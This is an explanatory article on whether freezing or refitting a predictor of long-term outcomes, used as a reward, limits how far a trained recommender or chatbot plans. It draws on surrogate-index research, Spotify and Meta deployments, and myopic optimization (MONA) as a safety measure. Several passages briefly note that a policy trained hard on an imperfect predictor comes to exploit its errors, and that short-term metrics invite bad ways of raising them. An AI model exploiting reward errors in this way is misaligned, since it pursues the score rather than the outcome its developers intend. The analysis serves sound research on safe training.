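# Frozen and continually refit predictors of long-term outcomes as training rewards

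## What does it mean to freeze or refit a predictor of long-term outcomes?

An outcome predictor is a model that estimates a long-term outcome from information available at or soon after an action. A streaming service might use one to estimate, from a user's first week, the chance that he will still be active in 90 days. Firms use such models to forecast and to judge experiments. They can also use the estimates as rewards to train another system, such as a recommender or chatbot, which learns to choose actions that earn high estimates. Developers can freeze the predictor, which means fitting it once and leaving it unchanged while they train the system on it, or refit it at intervals on outcomes that the system has produced in the meantime. This choice affects accuracy and may also affect how far ahead the trained system plans.

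### Outcomes that arrive too late

Predictors are needed because long-term outcomes take too long to measure directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with people from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on such platforms run for three days to three months, and the participants all agreed that the outcomes their firms care about take longer than that to measure. The workshop's standard problem was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, given seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. A similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change would be to the language model or its instructions.

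Spotify faced the same problem with new podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) defines success as the number of days, out of the 59 after a successful recommendation, on which the user engages with the show. Waiting for the full count delays learning about each new show by two months, while the first day's listening is available sooner but measures something different. The researchers therefore trained a model on earlier shows to forecast the full count from the first few days.

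The short-term number alone is often enough. The workshop participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, and Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off quality terms in its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. The Netflix figure also describes ordinary product changes, whereas training a system to raise a short-term number searches much more thoroughly for ways to raise it, including bad ones.

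### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards. A state, s, is what the system has to go on when it acts: for a podcast recommender, the user's listening history and perhaps the time of day. An action, a, is what it does, such as showing a particular podcast. A policy, π, is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, define two quantities for a recommender in use at Spotify, and with r for the real reward on each day they come to this:

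V_π(s) = the expected sum of r from now on, starting in s, if π chooses every action

Q_π(s, a) = the same sum, if the system takes action a now and π chooses every action afterwards

V is the value of following a policy, and Q is the value of departing from it for one action and then returning to it. Suggesting a new podcast today may be worth much more if later recommendations will bring the show back to the user's attention than if they won't. The same action in the same state can therefore have a different Q when the later policy, which the subscript identifies, is different.

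Ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximizes today's reward plus the expected value of whatever state comes next. Myopic optimization drops the second term, so that each action answers only for its own immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a safety measure, and they point out that a short-sighted optimizer does not need a short-sighted reward. In their method an overseer judges how useful an action will be later on, and that judgment forms part of the action's immediate reward. An outcome predictor can play the overseer's part. If f(s, a) is its estimate, the myopic policy is simply

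π(s) = the action a that maximizes f(s, a)

All the foresight then comes from f. Farquhar and colleagues add the restriction that the judgment should not depend on observing what the agent's action led to. A refit predictor breaks this restriction, while a frozen one has learned from the consequences of an earlier policy's actions. Much of the dispute is over whether that difference is enough.

### The surrogate index and its assumptions

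Economists and statisticians reached the same device by another road. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start from a set of short-term measurements, M, and a person's characteristics before the intervention, X. The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome, Y, given both:

index = E(Y given M and X), estimated on old data in which Y has already arrived

Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates. It can use data on earlier pupils to predict graduation from mathematics and reading scores, and this prediction serves as an index. If the predictor is linear, the district estimates the effect on graduation by multiplying the effect of class size on each score by that score's weight in the predictor, then adding the results. To train a policy on the index, one sets the reward f(s, a) for each action to the average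 index that follows it.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early results relate to later ones. They then estimated Riverside's long-term effect from its first six quarters. The estimates came close to the effects over nine years, and for employment rates the standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-term results.

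Besides a fair experiment, this requires two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that once M and X are known, also knowing which action the person received doesn't improve the forecast of Y. This can fail when an index uses only clicks. If the index learns from informative advertisements, it will associate clicks with purchases. A clickbait advertisement then raises clicks without raising interest in the product, and the index predicts sales that never come. Adding time spent on the seller's website as another measurement reduces the error.

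Adding more measurements does not fix every problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect of an action runs through M, because something unobserved may drive both M and Y. For example, people with a lot of free time listen more this week and also stay longer, so the index overrates any action that raises this week's listening. In a bad case, engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

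The other assumption, comparability, is that the relation between M, X and Y in the old data also holds in the new data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as forms of invariance, with surrogacy being invariance across treated and untreated people and comparability being invariance across old and new data. A new policy can itself violate comparability, for instance by getting casual readers to open articles that only loyal readers used to open.

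Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions jointly have no testable implications when, as is usual, the old data lack the action and the new data lack the outcome. Many of the platform experts at the workshop doubted that the assumptions held for their own products, but acknowledged that a biased index can still inform a launch decision.

There is a further difficulty for AI systems, which rarely act once and then stop. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, give a stark example. Two policies pass through the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other earns nothing. No measurement before that step can tell them apart. Their weaker condition compares one old policy with one new policy and ignores all others: after the first h steps, the expected remaining reward must be the same under both. It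 is sufficient that

V_old(s_h) = V_new(s_h)

where s_h is the state when the short window closes. They offer a medical case in which this is plausible. A new drug helps more patients recover in the first five days, but patients who have recovered do equally well from then on under either treatment, provided that treatment continues. A recommender that goes on making better choices after the window closes violates the condition by its success.

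### The newspaper subscribers

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The target was revenue over three years. In August 2018 the researchers ran an experiment on about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They assigned the discount at random, with a higher probability for subscribers whom an existing model predicted were likely to cancel.

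The researchers predicted each subscriber's three-year revenue instead of waiting until 2021 to observe it. They based the predictions on the subscriber's revenue in the first six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website, using subscriber records from 2015 to 2018 to estimate how those measurements relate to three-year revenue. They then trained a targeting policy on the predictions. The policy would give the discount to 21% of subscribers and, by the index's estimate, earn $40 more per subscriber over three years than giving it to nobody (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

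In July 2019, the researchers used a version of that policy, with some randomness added, to choose whom to treat in a second experiment. It covered about 95,000 subscribers and six treatments, from a thank-you email to a deeper discount. The policy they learned from its results had an estimated gain of $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50).

Those figures come from the index itself, so a test against real revenue is more informative. Once 18 months had passed since the first experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one policy on the index and another on actual 18-month revenue, then valued both on actual revenue. The index-based policy was worth $8 less per subscriber, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies trained directly on the first few months' revenue showed no detectable gain over the status quo, and neither did one based on an index built from one month of measurements. The one-month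 result is unsurprising because the discount was still running.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the index was as good as the true outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had low statistical power. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers, so any difference in results could come only from the other 28%. The check also covered only 18 months of revenue, half the target period, so the study's main reported gain of $4–5 million over three years remains a projection.

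A policy only has to rank the actions correctly. Yang and colleagues show that, for this purpose, surrogacy and comparability can be replaced with the weaker condition that the index gets the sign of the difference in outcome between any two actions right for every type of subscriber. The policy stays the same if the index overstates the benefit of every useful discount by half, but small errors for subscribers near the break-even point can result in all of them getting the wrong offer.

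### Two procedures

The last step of the *Globe* method is to treat the new policy's deployment as a new experiment and repeat the procedure. Whether this counts as refitting depends on the data used to fit the next predictor. With a frozen predictor, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record states, actions and eventual outcomes under a reference policy, π₀.
2. Fit the predictor f₀ to that record.
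3. Freeze f₀.
4. Train a new policy myopically, with f₀'s estimate as the only reward for each action, and deploy it.

The developers can repeat the last step as often as they like, but f₀ does not change. With a refit predictor, they do the following instead.

1. Fit f₀ to the record of π₀, as before.
2. Train a new policy, π₁, myopically on f₀.
3. Deploy π₁.
4. Wait for its outcomes.
5. Refit the predictor on those outcomes to get f₁, and go back to step 2 with f₁ in place of f₀.

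A refit round is one pass through deploying, waiting, refitting and retraining. Within a round, training is exactly as myopic as it is with a frozen predictor, and the training code is the same. Refitting changes what f estimates. The record of π₀ includes whatever π₀ did after each action, so f₀ approximates Q under π₀, while f₁ is fitted to the record of π₁ and approximates Q under π₁. Maystre and colleagues draw the same parallel between surrogate indices and the value functions of RL. They updated Spotify's existing policy only once, but noted that repeatedly updating each part of the system would in theory reach the optimal policy, a process RL textbooks call policy iteration.

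How far a predictor's data lags behind the policy depends on how long outcomes take to arrive and how often the policy is updated, as well as how often the predictor is refit. If a service has a 90-day outcome and updates its policy every week, then even with weekly refits, the newest complete outcomes come from actions at least 90 days old, chosen by a policy about thirteen versions back. If a round counts as complete only when a policy's own outcomes have arrived, the service can fit in about four consecutive rounds a year. At the *Globe*, the policy changed after eleven months but the outcome took three years, so the policy of July 2019 could not have supplied a complete outcome before July 2022.

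The podcast system of McDonald and colleagues falls between frozen and continually refit. It takes its general model of how early days relate to later ones from past shows, but updates its estimate for each current show daily as listeners respond. That estimate eventually includes full 59-day outcomes, so new outcomes can enter the reward without anyone refitting the general model.

One claim is that freezing the predictor limits planning, because the policy can use only the foresight already in f₀, which predicts outcomes on the assumption that π₀ will act afterwards. On this view, people can also inspect f₀ before training and rely on what they found, because it does not change. A second claim is that refitting removes the limit on planning. Each new predictor values an action by the outcomes an already improved policy will later get from it, so a series of myopic rounds could approach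 the long-horizon optimization that each round avoids. Both claims are most plausible for a predictor without errors, but a real f₀ has errors, and a policy trained hard enough on it will come to depend on them.

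## How far ahead can a policy trained on a frozen predictor plan?

A frozen predictor can predict outcomes months ahead, but a policy trained on it is optimized only one decision at a time. The predictor scores each action as if the reference policy, π₀, will make all later decisions, so the scores leave out any benefit that depends on a later action π₀ would not take. How much this limits the policy depends on what π₀ did and how the developers fitted the predictor.

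### What the predictor estimates

Developers usually fit f₀ by making its estimates as close as possible, on average, to the recorded outcomes. With plenty of data, the estimate for an action in a state s is the mean outcome of the recorded cases of that action in s. This mean approaches Q under π₀ only if the record contains every action in every state and nothing outside s affected both the choice of action and the outcome. Maystre and colleagues meet both conditions by assuming that Spotify's existing recommender chooses partly at random, so that every eligible podcast has some chance of being chosen in every state. Differences in average outcome then reflect the recommendation rather than the kind of person who received it. Their Q is also narrower than the general definition, because they estimate the value of changing what one position on the screen shows on one day, while the existing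 system continues to fill every other position that day and every position afterwards.

The developers don't have to wait for the full outcome. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe a recommender at Meta in which bidders compete to have their items shown. They trained the predictor with SARSA, a standard RL algorithm that needs only pairs of consecutive interactions. It moves the estimate for each recorded state and action towards

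reward now + γ × current estimate for the next recorded state and action

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next recorded action is the one the existing policy really took, so these estimates also approach Q under that policy.

### The policy improvement theorem

If f₀ is accurate, choosing the action with the highest f₀ in every state is a policy improvement step. The justification for the name is a classic result from dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions. Let π₁ be the new policy. If

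Q_π₀(s, π₁(s)) ≥ V_π₀(s) in every state s

then

V_π₁(s) ≥ V_π₀(s) in every state s

The condition is about using π₁ once and then going back to π₀, but the conclusion is about using π₁ permanently. If π₁ chooses today's action for a user and π₀ chooses all later ones, then by the condition the expected total is no lower than if π₀ had chosen every action. The condition also holds in whatever state the user is in tomorrow, so π₁ can choose tomorrow's action too without lowering the total. Repeating this step replaces π₀ with π₁ for every action. Xu and colleagues write out the proof for discounted rewards, where the days still left to π₀ matter less and less as the substitution proceeds.

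A policy that maximizes Q meets the condition automatically, because it could always have picked what π₀ picks. More cautious policies can meet it as well. Meta's existing policy showed the item with the highest auction score, which is the bid multiplied by the expected rate of immediate conversions (purchases or subscriptions, for example). The new policy maximized a mixture:

(1 − α) × auction score + α × estimated Q

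When the two policies choose different items, the new policy's item must have the lower auction score, so the new policy can only have chosen it because its Q is higher. The condition therefore holds for any α above 0, if the estimates are exact. Q measures long-run conversions here, so the guarantee covers those and not revenue.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the value of π₁. The real value can exceed anything f₀ predicted, because those predictions are for π₀ choosing all later actions, when in fact π₁ keeps choosing them. If f₀ is inaccurate, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed, and f₀ is usually least accurate for actions that π₀ rarely took.

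### An example with three stages

A hypothetical service tries to maximize the number of future sessions, and each of its users is at stage 0, 1 or 2. It can either "serve" or "nudge" a user. Serving gives the user what they came for and ends the episode, after which they return for 10 more sessions. Nudging presses the user to come more often, which moves them up a stage but loses 1 session because it annoys them. At stage 2, a nudge ends the episode and creates a habit that adds 20 sessions.

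The reference policy serves except for rare random nudges, which give the predictor some examples of what follows a nudge. At stage 0, a nudge loses 1 session and takes the user to stage 1, where the reference policy almost always serves and the user comes back 10 times. The predictor therefore scores the nudge at 10 − 1 = 9. By the same calculation, a nudge scores 9 at stage 1 and 20 − 1 = 19 at stage 2.

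| Stage | Score for serving | Score for nudging | What the policy learns | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Serve | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Serve | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | Nudge | 19 |

The best plan from stage 0 is three nudges, which lose 3 sessions and gain 20, but a policy trained on the frozen predictor never finds it. Once the policy nudges at stage 2, reaching stage 2 is worth 19 sessions instead of 10, so a nudge at stage 1 is worth 18. But f₀ still scores that nudge at 9, because it was trained on users whom the reference policy served at stage 2. Correcting the score requires outcomes from the new policy, which refitting supplies.

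More training does not let the policy plan further ahead. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a step of policy improvement from the many training iterations inside it. Training may run for millions of iterations, but at stage 0 each one compares the same two values, 9 and 10. Predicting a longer outcome does not help either. In the example, f₀ already counts every future session, but it counts them for users whom the reference policy went on to serve. The predictor therefore allows for only one new decision, whether it covers 90 days or ten years.

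The theorem holds in this example but guarantees little. Users at stage 2 gain 9 sessions and nobody loses any. But if everyone starts at stage 0 and the service stops nudging at random, no user ever reaches stage 2, and the new policy does exactly what the old one did.

Even this result requires a large record. Suppose that all users start at stage 0 and that the reference policy nudges at random 1% of the time. On average, one user in a million then receives three nudges in a row. A record of a million users would contain about one nudge at stage 2, and the policy's only improvement depends on the score for nudging at that stage.

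The result also depends on how often the reference policy nudges at random. If it nudges with probability p at every stage, stage 2 is worth 10 + 9p under that policy, and a nudge at stage 1 scores 9 + 9p. This beats serving when p exceeds one ninth. With p at one fifth, a nudge at stage 1 scores 10.8, so the policy learns to nudge at both stage 1 and stage 2. Users at stage 1 then return for 18 sessions, far more than the predicted 10.8, because the new policy always nudges at stage 2, while the reference policy does so only a fifth of the time. A nudge at stage 0 still scores only about 9.2, and would beat serving only if p were above about 0.39.

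A policy trained on a frozen predictor will therefore take several new actions in a row if each looks worth taking on the assumption that the old policy resumes right afterwards. It won't learn to make a sacrifice that only its own later actions would make worthwhile.

### Logs from more than one policy

The main exception is when the record already contains most of the plan. Suppose half of the record came from a second policy, which matched the reference policy at stage 0 but always nudged at stages 1 and 2. Of the users who got a random nudge at stage 0, half were then under the reference policy and returned for 10 sessions, while the other half were under the second policy and returned for 18. The average is 14, so after subtracting 1 for the nudge, the predictor scores nudging at stage 0 at 13, compared with 10 for serving.

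At stage 1, nearly all the recorded nudges came from the second policy, so a nudge there scores close to 18. At stage 2, a nudge scores 19, as before. Training on the frozen predictor now teaches the policy to make all three nudges, although neither of the old policies would deliberately have done so. The predictor's score of 13 for the first nudge is too low, since the full plan is worth 17, but the policy can still learn the plan because the right action only has to score higher than the alternative.

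If the second policy was in charge for a share q of the users who got a nudge at stage 0, the score is 9 + 8q, which exceeds 10 when q is more than one eighth. This assumes that the predictor's input doesn't show which policy was in charge. If the input includes the date or the software version, the predictor may learn a score of 9 for the first policy and 17 for the second, and what the new policy learns will depend on which date or version the developers enter during training.

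So the one-decision limit applies to how far a policy can go beyond the behaviour in its log, and few companies have a log from a single policy. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, note that production systems tend to be retrained often on new user feedback. A log that spans several years may mix many policies, and every A/B test adds another. Anyone relying on a frozen predictor to limit planning needs to know which policies produced the log and what they did after the actions in question.

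Experiments with simulated robots are consistent with the exception. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated Q for whatever policy had produced a fixed data set, then made a single improvement step while keeping the new policy fairly close to the data. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the new policy for a one-legged hopping robot scored 83 with data from a middling policy and 102 when the data also included an expert's runs. Copying the data scored about 50 and 48 respectively, so the rise from 83 to 102 did not come from having better behaviour to imitate on average. For the other two robots, copying also improved when the expert's runs were added, so their results are less informative.

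A policy can also fail to recover good behaviour that is rare in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes a U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the far end. Of the 100 walks in the data, one followed the best route and 99 were random, and a quarter of all moves sent the walker to a random place. The researchers estimated Q under this mixture and took one improvement step. The estimated values fell so quickly with distance from the goal that the resulting policy was far from optimal. The one good walk changed the averages too little, much as a share below one eighth does in the three-stage example.

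### When the fitting method does the planning

The same 100 walks were enough for implicit Q-learning, the method that gives the maze paper its title. It recovered values close to the true optimum and, unlike SARSA, does not take the record's later actions as given. Methods of this family move each estimate towards something like

reward now + γ × highest estimate for any action in the next state

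Implicit Q-learning uses a softer version of the maximum that considers only actions in the data. In the three-stage example, with no discounting, the full maximum assigns a value of 19 to a nudge at stage 2, 19 − 1 = 18 to a nudge at stage 1, and 17 to a nudge at stage 0. The predictor can learn these values from the reference policy's record, because that policy's random nudges show how users move between stages. If the developers froze this predictor and trained a policy on it myopically, the policy would learn the whole plan.

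A frozen predictor limits how far ahead a policy can plan only if it estimates outcomes as they occurred under the policies in the record. If a frozen predictor instead estimates what would follow if the best action were taken at every later point, the planning is already built into its estimates before the policy starts to learn.

Looking further ahead on fixed data is often unreliable, though. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a single improvement step with two alternatives that kept re-estimating Q as the policy changed, without collecting new data. One finished each estimate before the next improvement step, and the other alternated between estimation and improvement after every small update. On data from a middling policy, a simulated hopping robot scored 83 after a single step, against 53 and 54 for the alternatives. A simulated cheetah scored 56, against 41 and 47. They attribute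 the difference to errors in the Q estimates, which later steps exploit and spread.

The order changed when the data came from random behaviour. The cheetah scored 7 after a single step, and 14 and 16 with the alternatives. Random behaviour seldom leads to large rewards, so its Q-function contains little information about how to reach them. When the researchers mixed in data from the middling policy, a surprisingly small amount was enough for a single step to score highest again. This suggests that the limit to one decision hurts performance least where the reference policy is already decent, as it probably is at most companies that run a recommender.

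Developers can also repeat the training without changing the predictor. They often penalize a policy for moving far from a reference policy, and they may then train again with the resulting policy as the new reference. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) prove in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that, with the predictor held fixed, two such stages can reach policies that a single stage cannot reach at any penalty strength.

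Whether extra stages add anything depends on how one measures the distance between policies. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. If training penalizes this divergence and nothing else restricts the policy, the best new policy is found by multiplying each action's old probability by exp(hA) and rescaling, where A is the action's advantage over the average and h is larger when the penalty is weaker. Two stages at h/2 together multiply the probability by exp(hA), the same as one stage at h. In experiments by Choi and colleagues with a predictor that did not depend on the policy, extra stages improved results on some tasks and led to collapse on others. Their larger gains came from a different method, in which the first policy in the chain also influenced how the predictor learned.

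These extra stages can bring a policy closer to the action that f₀ scores highest, or lead it there by a different route, but they don't change the scores. At stage 0 of the example, serving still earns 10 and a nudge still earns 9, no matter how many times the developers repeat the training.

### Single updates at Spotify and Meta

Both Spotify and Meta have tested a single improvement step on real users. Spotify's existing policy filled a banner on the home screen with the podcast that the user was most likely to start. Maystre and colleagues instead chose the podcast with the highest value of

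chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

where the later days are the 59 that follow. They estimated that number from users who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app. The estimates therefore include whatever the existing recommender did to bring those users back.

The July 2024 version of their paper reports a one-week test in 12 markets, in which each user got a single recommendation. For 37% of users, all the compared policies picked the same show. Among the rest, the new policy led to 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show over 60 days and 32% more days of listening to it, even though fewer people tried the show. Because the test changed just one recommendation per user, it comes very close to the situation Q describes. The predicted numbers of listening days also closely matched the results.

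A second test used the new scores for nine weeks to rank a whole row of suggested podcasts every time a user opened the home screen. The estimates assume a return to the old policy, but in this test the new policy kept acting. The policy improvement theorem still gives a reason to expect a gain. Users listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes in total in the eighth week, and spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered shows over the first six weeks. These percentages aren't comparable with the 81%, which counts only the recommended show and only users for whom the choice of policy made a difference.

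Maystre and colleagues write that they were satisfied with one update because it already brought a substantial improvement. They also describe obstacles that would make further updates difficult. Separate teams run different parts of the app, and the effect of a single recommendation is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in how much people listen. Measuring that effect on all podcast listening, without the researchers' assumptions about habits with particular shows, would have required more than 120,000 times as much data.

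Meta's reasons, which Xu and colleagues gave in August 2023, were more about caution. Auctions are the main source of revenue for advertising platforms, so the researchers did not want to move far from the existing policy without exhaustive experiments. They had no simulator of user behaviour for testing anything more ambitious. They also pointed out that logs rarely cover enough states and actions for algorithms that search for the best possible policy. They chose α so that the prediction of long-run conversions, which covered about two weeks, made up less than 8% of an item's score.

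The test ran for six weeks, with about 40 million users under each policy. The new policy raised the number of conversions and the conversion rate by 4–10%, while the number of items shown stayed about the same. That is a large effect for such a small change to the scores, but the paper gives no figures for revenue or user satisfaction.

Neither paper reports a deliberate second improvement step. However, Meta's researchers retrained their predictor every 12 hours on recent interactions to keep up with changes in the data. During the test, the new policy handled only 2% of users. If the training data came from all users, nearly all the new outcomes still came from the old policy, and the predictor kept estimating Q under that policy. After a full launch, the predictor would be retrained on outcomes from the new policy, which would begin another improvement step even if nobody intended one.

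## How does refitting on fresh outcomes bring back long-horizon optimization?

After a refit, the predictor scores each action as if the current policy, rather than the reference policy, will make the later decisions. The current policy has already improved, so the new scores give credit for actions that lead to good outcomes only because of that improvement, and the next round of training can reinforce those actions. Several rounds of myopic training can therefore produce a plan that no single round would have found.

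### Three rounds of the example

In the three-stage example, serving brings 10 more sessions, while a nudge loses 1 session and brings a gain only at stage 2, where it adds 20. Training on the frozen predictor, f₀, produced a policy that nudges at stage 2 and serves everywhere else.

Suppose the developers deploy this policy, π₁, with a few random actions mixed in, and wait for outcomes. Some users at stage 1 get a random nudge and move to stage 2. The reference policy would almost always have served them there, and they would have come back 10 times. π₁ nudges them again, which brings 19 sessions. On average, 19 − 1 = 18 sessions now follow a nudge at stage 1, up from 9. The refit predictor, f₁, reflects the new average, so the policy that maximizes f₁ nudges at stage 1 as well.

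At stage 0, a nudge still scores 9 under f₁, because π₁ serves the users who arrive at stage 1. The second refit, f₂, raises that score to 17, because a user at stage 1 is worth 18 sessions under π₂, and π₃ then carries out the whole plan.

| Predictor | Nudge at stage 0 | Nudge at stage 1 | Nudge at stage 2 | Where the new policy nudges | Average sessions per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ (frozen) | 9 | 9 | 19 | Stage 2 | 10.45 |
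| f₁ (one refit) | 9 | 18 | 19 | Stages 1 and 2 | 10.85 |
| f₂ (two refits) | 17 | 18 | 19 | All three stages | 17.15 |

Serving scores 10 throughout. The averages are for an assumed population in which 90% of users start at stage 0 and 5% start at each of the other stages, and they exclude the few random actions. The average under the reference policy is 10.

The first two policies therefore bring gains of about 4%, and the third brings a gain of 58%. The plan grows backwards from its last step, so the early rounds benefit only the few users who start near its end. The third round connects it to stage 0, where nearly everyone starts. Based on the first two gains, one would have expected the third to be even smaller. If every user started at stage 0, the averages would be 10, 10, 10 and 17, and the first two improvements would not show up in the results.

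### The guarantee after k refits

This alternation between estimating the current policy's value and improving the policy is policy iteration, and a short derivation shows how far ahead it plans. Let Wₙ(s) be the best expected total from state s for someone who can choose the next n actions freely and must then hand over to π₀. With no free choices,

W₀(s) = V_π₀(s)

and each further choice adds one step of optimization:

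Wₙ₊₁(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of (reward now + expected Wₙ in the next state)

Write Vₙ for the value under πₙ. The claim is that Vₙ(s) ≥ Wₙ(s) in every state. For n = 0 the two sides are equal. Now suppose that the claim holds for some n. The next policy, πₙ₊₁, picks the action with the highest Q under πₙ, and afterwards it keeps choosing actions itself instead of returning to πₙ. By the policy improvement theorem, that continuation is worth at least as much as πₙ's, so

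Vₙ₊₁(s) ≥ the highest value of (reward now + expected Vₙ in the next state)

Since Vₙ is at least Wₙ in every state, the right-hand side is at least Wₙ₊₁(s). The claim therefore holds for n + 1 too, and by induction for every n.

After k refits, the developers have a policy πₖ₊₁ that does at least as well as optimizing k + 1 decisions and then following the reference policy. With k = 0, this is the guarantee for a frozen predictor. If no user faces more than H decisions, H − 1 refits are enough to reach the long-horizon optimum. In the example, H is 3 and reaching the optimum takes exactly two refits.

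When there is no last decision, the policy approaches the optimum gradually. With a discount factor γ, each round reduces the largest possible shortfall to at most γ times its previous value. If γ = 0.9, the largest shortfall after ten rounds is at most 35% of what it was under the reference policy.

The bound is a minimum, and policy iteration can move faster. If the reference policy in the example nudges at random a fifth of the time, π₁ already nudges at stages 1 and 2, and the plan is complete after one refit.

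Errors in the scores weaken the guarantee. If every score is within ε of the truth, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε. Over H decisions, a round can lower the policy's value by as much as 2εH. Small errors therefore matter more in long interactions, where refitting can also add the most planning.

### A learned reward for a short-sighted agent

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses a similar loop to address a different problem. RL algorithms often become unstable when γ is close to 1, so engineers choose a lower value, and the agent then neglects late rewards. *Reward Tweaking* leaves γ low and changes the reward instead. Its algorithm repeats four steps.

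1. The agent acts for one episode, and the algorithm adds the record to a store of earlier episodes.
2. It draws a batch of stretches from the store and compares their real total rewards.
3. It adjusts a learned reward so that stretches with higher real totals also have higher discounted totals of the learned reward.
4. It trains the agent on the learned reward.

The agent never receives the real reward directly. As its behaviour changes, new kinds of episodes enter the store and change the learned reward, much as fresh outcomes change a refit predictor.

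Tessler and Mannor argue informally that the agent converges to the optimal policy if it keeps some chance of producing every possible episode, so that each one appears infinitely often. This is a very strong condition, because even two actions to choose from at each of 30 decisions give more than a billion possible action sequences.

Their proof that a suitable reward exists also requires γ above 0, so it doesn't cover a fully myopic agent, and they give a counterexample for that case. From state A, an agent can go to E for a total of 1, or to B, where it can continue to C for a total of 2 or to D for a total of −1. A myopic agent at A receives only one reward for entering B. That reward can't be both higher than E's, because B can lead to C, and lower than E's, because B can lead to D.

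A refit predictor does not have to rank every path, however. Suppose the reference policy almost always goes from B to D. The first predictor then scores B at about −1, so the new policy avoids B from state A. But it still learns to choose C when it is at B. After one refit, B scores 2 and the policy goes there. The right score for B depends on what the policy will do there, and refitting keeps the score up to date.

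The experiments with reward tweaking are encouraging but limited. In a small grid world, an agent receives −1 for each step towards a goal, but only −0.5 for a step inside a puddle. With γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11, while the best route gives −6.5. With a modified reward, even a fully myopic agent takes the best route. Tessler and Mannor calculated that reward from a formula that already contains the optimal values, so the test shows that a myopic agent can carry out a long plan, but not whether their algorithm would have learned the reward.

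They did learn the reward for a simulated hopping robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps. With γ at 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead, the average score rose from about 3,200 to about 3,400. They ran each setting five times, and the results varied more between runs as the planning horizon got shorter.

### How long a round takes

Suppose the outcome is the number of sessions over 90 days and the company already has the records it needs to fit f₀. It deploys π₁ on day 0. The first complete outcomes arrive on day 90, so the company can't fit f₁ and train π₂ until then. Outcomes under π₂ arrive from day 180, the earliest the company can train π₃, the policy with the full plan. In practice it would take longer, because by those dates only people who used the service on the first day of each deployment have complete outcomes. If each refit needs 30 days' worth of users,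 a round lasts 120 days and the company can train π₃ on day 240.

Predictors trained with SARSA don't need complete outcomes, because they learn from one interaction to the next. In the example, f₀ already gives a nudge at stage 2 a score of 19. Once π₁ nudges a user at stage 2 who got there through a random nudge at stage 1, the estimate for the earlier nudge can start to move towards −1 + 19 = 18. If users come back every day, f₁ could be ready within days and f₂ a few days later. The loop can therefore be quick even when outcomes take a long time, especially at a company that retrains such a predictor twice a day, as Meta did for its auctions.

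This is fast, but each estimate depends on other estimates, so an error in the estimate for stage 2 spreads to stage 1 and then to stage 0.

### What the loop needs

The log has to include users in the states where a plan's later steps take place. If everyone in the example starts at stage 0 and the service nudges at random 1% of the time, the first improvement depends on the one user in a million who gets three nudges in a row, and without random nudges it doesn't happen at all.

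The first step is the hardest to learn, and each success makes the next one easier because fewer random nudges have to coincide. Once π₁ nudges everyone at stage 2, only two random nudges have to coincide, so one user in 10,000 provides evidence about nudging at stage 1. Once π₂ is in place, one user in 100 provides evidence about nudging at stage 0. With a million users per round, the number of informative records rises from 1 in the first round to 100 in the second and 10,000 in the third.

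The policy also has to vary its actions. If π₂ always serves at stage 0, its record contains no nudges there, so refitting adds no information about them. The predictor may keep the old score of 9, leaving the average at 10.85, or it may extrapolate from other states and be wrong in either direction. Chatbots are especially prone to this problem because a trained model may give nearly the same reply every time. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) suggests telling the model to vary its tone, emoji use and reply length at random while it collects data. But those outcomes then come from the more varied policy, and the developers have to correct for the difference before they can estimate the value of the policy they care about.

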